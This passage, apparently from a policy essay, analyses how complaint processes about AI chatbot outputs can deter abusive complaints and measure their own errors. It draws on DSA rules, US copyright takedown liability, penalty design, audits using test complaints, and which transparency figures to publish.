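The developer should notify anyone whose work or reputation a remedy affects, such as the chemist who criticised the magnesium tablets, and let that person appeal. The panel could also review a random sample of upheld complaints without waiting for an appeal. For a broad remedy, such as blocking a name, it should appoint someone to argue for the users who would lose the information.

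A right to appeal also has to be easy to use. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission announced its provisional view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively.

### Suspending people who misuse the process

Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 23 of the DSA. Under this rule, if someone frequently files "manifestly unfounded" notices or appeals, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. It must judge each case individually.

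Google first sends a written warning. If the misuse continues, it suspends the person for up to six months, closing their requests without assessing them. The person can appeal, but only by post.

Google received about 1.69 million legal notices in the first half of 2025 and suspended only 67 users for repeatedly sending unfounded ones. Maynard counts 438 such suspensions across all very large platforms in the second half of 2025.

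One explanation is that few notices were abusive. Another is that platforms accept bad notices and so don't count them as unfounded. About 931,000 of Google's notices alleged defamation on Google Maps. Google took about 934,000 actions on all its Maps notices, and software alone handled 617,000 of them. One notice can lead to several actions, so these figures don't show what share of notices succeeded. But when a business uses a false notice to get an honest review removed, that notice won't count as unfounded unless somebody reverses the decision.

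Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded appeals and concludes that platforms suspend many more people for these than for unfounded reports. YouTube accounts for 1.52 million of the suspensions, but that figure may not be a count of people. Google's previous report stated that YouTube does not restrict users' appeals, and it listed 114,362 blocked appeals about YouTube advertisements separately. Without YouTube, about 137,000 suspensions remain, so the gap is still very large. A complaints process that followed this pattern would penalise people who defend an output more often than people who attack one.

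Suspension, like a limit on complaints per person, misses one-off campaigns such as the 400 magnesium letters. A rule against misuse needs to cover an organiser who knowingly supplies a false letter for others to send.

Closing all of a person's requests unread is too harsh for AI complaints, because someone who has filed ten bad complaints may be the first to notice a dangerous drug dose. The process could still accept their reports of serious danger, and other reports with new evidence, such as a laboratory result.

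### Liability for knowing falsehoods

American copyright law relies on lawsuits to deter abuse of takedown notices and counter-notices. A copyright owner can get material taken offline by sending the platform a notice, and whoever posted it can send a counter-notice to have it restored. Neither needs a judge's approval first. Section 512(f) of the copyright statute makes either side liable for a material misrepresentation they knew was false.

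Anyone can use YouTube's web form for removal requests, and Google's *Transparency Report* acknowledges "a significant amount of abuse". In 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6 per cent of requests through the form were probably false claims of ownership, according to a TorrentFreak article reposted on macaw.me.

Few people who send false notices are penalised. Goldman (2026) writes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that courts have for more than 20 years strictly applied the requirement that the sender knew the notice was false. Under *Rossi*, a leading case, liability depends on what the sender actually believed, however unreasonable that belief was. Some courts have begun to count wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth, as knowledge.

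In *Channel 781 v. WCAC*, a non-profit group that shares newsworthy video clips sued WCAC, the copyright owner that had the clips taken down. Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* reports that the case failed before trial because the court found no evidence from which a jury could conclude that WCAC lacked a sincere belief in its claim. EFF, which plans to appeal, points out that the judge thought WCAC's analysis "may have been deficient" and might have disagreed with it on the law. Neither point affected the outcome, because the test was whether WCAC sincerely believed its claim.

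Evidence of knowledge sometimes turns up. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, discussed in Goldman's *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (2026), Cordova alleged that one of the people who sent counter-notices demanded $9,000 from him at the same time, said he knew the notices would get the videos restored, and warned that YouTube might penalise Cordova's channel. These allegations were enough for the claim to continue, though not to win it. There is much less evidence to find when abusers don't reveal what they know. Goldman writes in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* that when plaintiffs do win, it is often because the other side never responded.

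Cost also stops many people from testing a claim in court. At the end of YouTube's process for disputing automated copyright claims, the video goes back up unless the claimant sues. The TorrentFreak article reports that 10,698 disputes reached this stage in 2025 and that fewer than 1 per cent led to a lawsuit. Some claimants may have realised they were wrong, and others may have had good claims that were not worth a lawyer's fees.

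### Dismissing weak lawsuits early

Courts can also make abuse more expensive by dismissing a weak lawsuit early and ordering the plaintiff to pay the defendant's costs. This matters most when someone sues to silence a true statement and expects the defendant to give in.

In the earlier example, a developer expected to spend 2 units on lawyers to defend a true answer but only 0.1 to remove it, so giving in was cheaper. Suppose early dismissal cuts the legal bill to 0.3 units, and the developer has an 80 per cent chance of recovering it. The expected cost of defending the answer then falls to 0.06 units, which is less than the cost of removing it.

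An early test can also defeat good claims if it requires evidence that only the developer has. Starbuck could not have known at the start how many people had seen Google's disclaimers. A judge could first ask only for evidence the claimant can reasonably get, such as proof that the statement is false, and consider the rest after the developer has produced its records. Having to pay a large company's full legal bill could ruin a sincere claimant who fails this test, so courts could cap the amount unless there is evidence of bad faith.

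### How much proof a penalty should require

A fine that is easy to impose deters honest people from complaining. Suppose a correction is worth £60 to someone with a valid complaint, and the process wrongly rejects 8 per cent of valid complaints. If every rejected complaint brought a £1,000 fine, the expected fine would be £80 and the expected benefit only about £55, so a sensible person would not complain.

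Now suppose reviewers can fine only people who knew their complaint was false, and they wrongly fine 1 honest complainant in 1,000. The expected fine for an honest complainant drops to £1. But it is hard to prove what someone knew, so perhaps only 2 per cent of dishonest complainants are fined. Their expected fine is £20, which is too little to deter a company that expects to gain £5,000 by removing a true answer.

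A bigger fine doesn't solve this. It would have to exceed £250,000 to outweigh a £5,000 gain at a 2 per cent risk. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying that much would cost an honest person £250 on average, far more than the correction is worth to them.

A better approach is to scale the penalty to the strength of the proof. If someone has filed several baseless complaints about the same output, reviewers could put their next complaint at the back of the queue or ask for a supporting document. This requires no finding about motive and does little harm if the person was sincere. Suspension should require a warning and a longer record of baseless complaints. Fines should require direct evidence of dishonesty, such as an invented transcript or a message telling witnesses to pretend they were confused.

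Losing a complaint should never by itself count as misuse. WCAC might have been wrong about copyright without being dishonest, as might someone who misunderstands defamation law after a chatbot accuses them of a crime. The rules should apply to developers too. A developer that invents a leading prompt to discredit a complainant has abused the process at least as badly as someone who crops a screenshot.

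### An audit by test complaints

Appeals and penalties don't show how often a process makes mistakes, because most mistakes never reach anyone who could count them. An auditor can measure them by submitting complaints whose correct outcome is already known. This extends a proposal by Evans and colleagues for organisations that would try to make released AI systems state falsehoods and then publish what they found, as consumer groups do with other products. The DSA already requires very large platforms to have a yearly outside audit, as KPMG notes, so regular inspection of this kind would not be a new burden in principle.

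The auditor first collects outputs that laboratory results, court records or similar evidence have shown to be true or false. Volunteers then complain about these outputs through the ordinary form, without the reviewers knowing which complaints are tests. Some complaints should be badly written and others should read as if a law firm wrote them, because a process that favours good writing will fail people who cannot afford help. One senior person at the developer needs to know about the tests, so that they can stop a successful false complaint from removing a true answer.

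Suppose the process upholds 92 per cent of the valid test complaints and 15 per cent of the invalid ones. If only 50 of the next 1,000 real complaints are valid, the process will uphold 46 of them, along with about 143 of the 950 invalid ones. About three-quarters of the complaints it upholds will be invalid, even though its test rates look respectable.

The table compares this with a stricter review that upholds 80 per cent of valid complaints and 4 per cent of invalid ones.

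| | Original review | Stricter review |
|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints upheld | 46 | 40 |
| Valid complaints missed | 4 | 10 |
| Invalid complaints upheld | About 143 | 38 |
| Share of upheld complaints that are wrong | 76% | 49% |

The stricter review avoids about 105 wrongful suppressions but misses six more deceptions, or roughly 17 suppressions avoided for each extra deception missed. It is the better choice if a missed deception does less than about 17 times as much harm as a wrongful suppression. That was true of the magnesium answer, where the ratio was 9 to 1, but would not be true of a dangerous drug dose with a ratio of 100 to 1. A process may therefore need different standards for different subjects.

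Reviewing upheld complaints a second time might work better than either. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, the process would uphold about 42 valid complaints and 21 invalid ones, so only a third of upheld complaints would be invalid. This would require about 189 extra reviews. But two people who read the same misleading file will often make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should look for fresh evidence.

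The share of upheld complaints that were wrongly upheld also depends on the proportion of complaints that are valid. If 500 of the 1,000 complaints were valid, the original review would be wrong in only 14 per cent of the cases it upheld. If an organiser added another 1,000 invalid complaints to the first example, the share would rise to 86 per cent, even though the reviewers were just as careful.

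The process can estimate the share of valid complaints from its own records:

share valid = (share of all complaints upheld − share of invalid tests upheld) ÷ (share of valid tests upheld − share of invalid tests upheld)

In the first example it upholds 18.85 per cent of all complaints, so the estimate is (18.85 − 15) ÷ (92 − 15), or 5 per cent. But if the true rate for invalid complaints were 17 per cent instead of 15, the estimate would halve to about 2.5 per cent. With 200 invalid tests, the margin of error around 15 per cent is about 5 points either way, so a useful estimate needs several thousand tests or several years of results. The tests must also resemble real complaints. If they are easier to judge, the audit will make the process look better than it is.

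Paired complaints can reveal political bias. The auditor might send reviewers 100 valid complaints about false claims about one party's politicians and 100 closely matched complaints for the other party. If reviewers upheld 90 of the first group and 70 of the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the appointing bodies should find out what caused it.

Test complaints cannot measure deception that nobody reports, so the auditor would have to check a random sample of the chatbot's answers. Expert groups' records offer a cheaper but rougher check. The French child protection group e-Enfance (2026), a "trusted flagger" under the DSA, found that more than half of the content it reported on Snapchat, YouTube and Facebook stayed online, as did nearly three-quarters on X. Some of its reports may have been mistaken, but figures like these can show auditors which platforms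 to examine.

### Figures to publish

According to the European Commission, platforms in the EU must already publish the number of notices they receive, the error rates of their automated moderation, out-of-court disputes and suspensions for misuse. Common rules have not yet made these figures reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first standardised reports from eight large platforms and found problems with all of them. Some companies gave conflicting figures through different channels. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

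An AI complaints process should publish fewer numbers and define each one clearly:

- How many complaints it received, from how many people, about how many outputs.
- The shares of valid and invalid test complaints it upheld, with the number of tests.
- The estimated share of upheld complaints that were wrong, with its margin of error.
- Appeals and reversals for each side, with defaults listed separately, and the number of rulings the developer carried out.
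- Typical waiting times, including the slowest tenth of cases.
- Warnings, suspensions and fines, and how many of them an appeal overturned.

It should give separate results for officials, companies and private individuals, so outsiders can see whether power helps a complainant. An outside auditor should hold the underlying records and check the totals.

The test figures matter most because the others are easy to misread. The reversal rate could fall because appeals became harder to file, and penalties could be rare because reviewers uphold most false complaints. Those running the process should withhold some details until they have fixed the weaknesses those details reveal. If the results showed that reviewers upheld 30 per cent of invalid complaints about medical answers, attackers who read them before the fix would know to target those answers.
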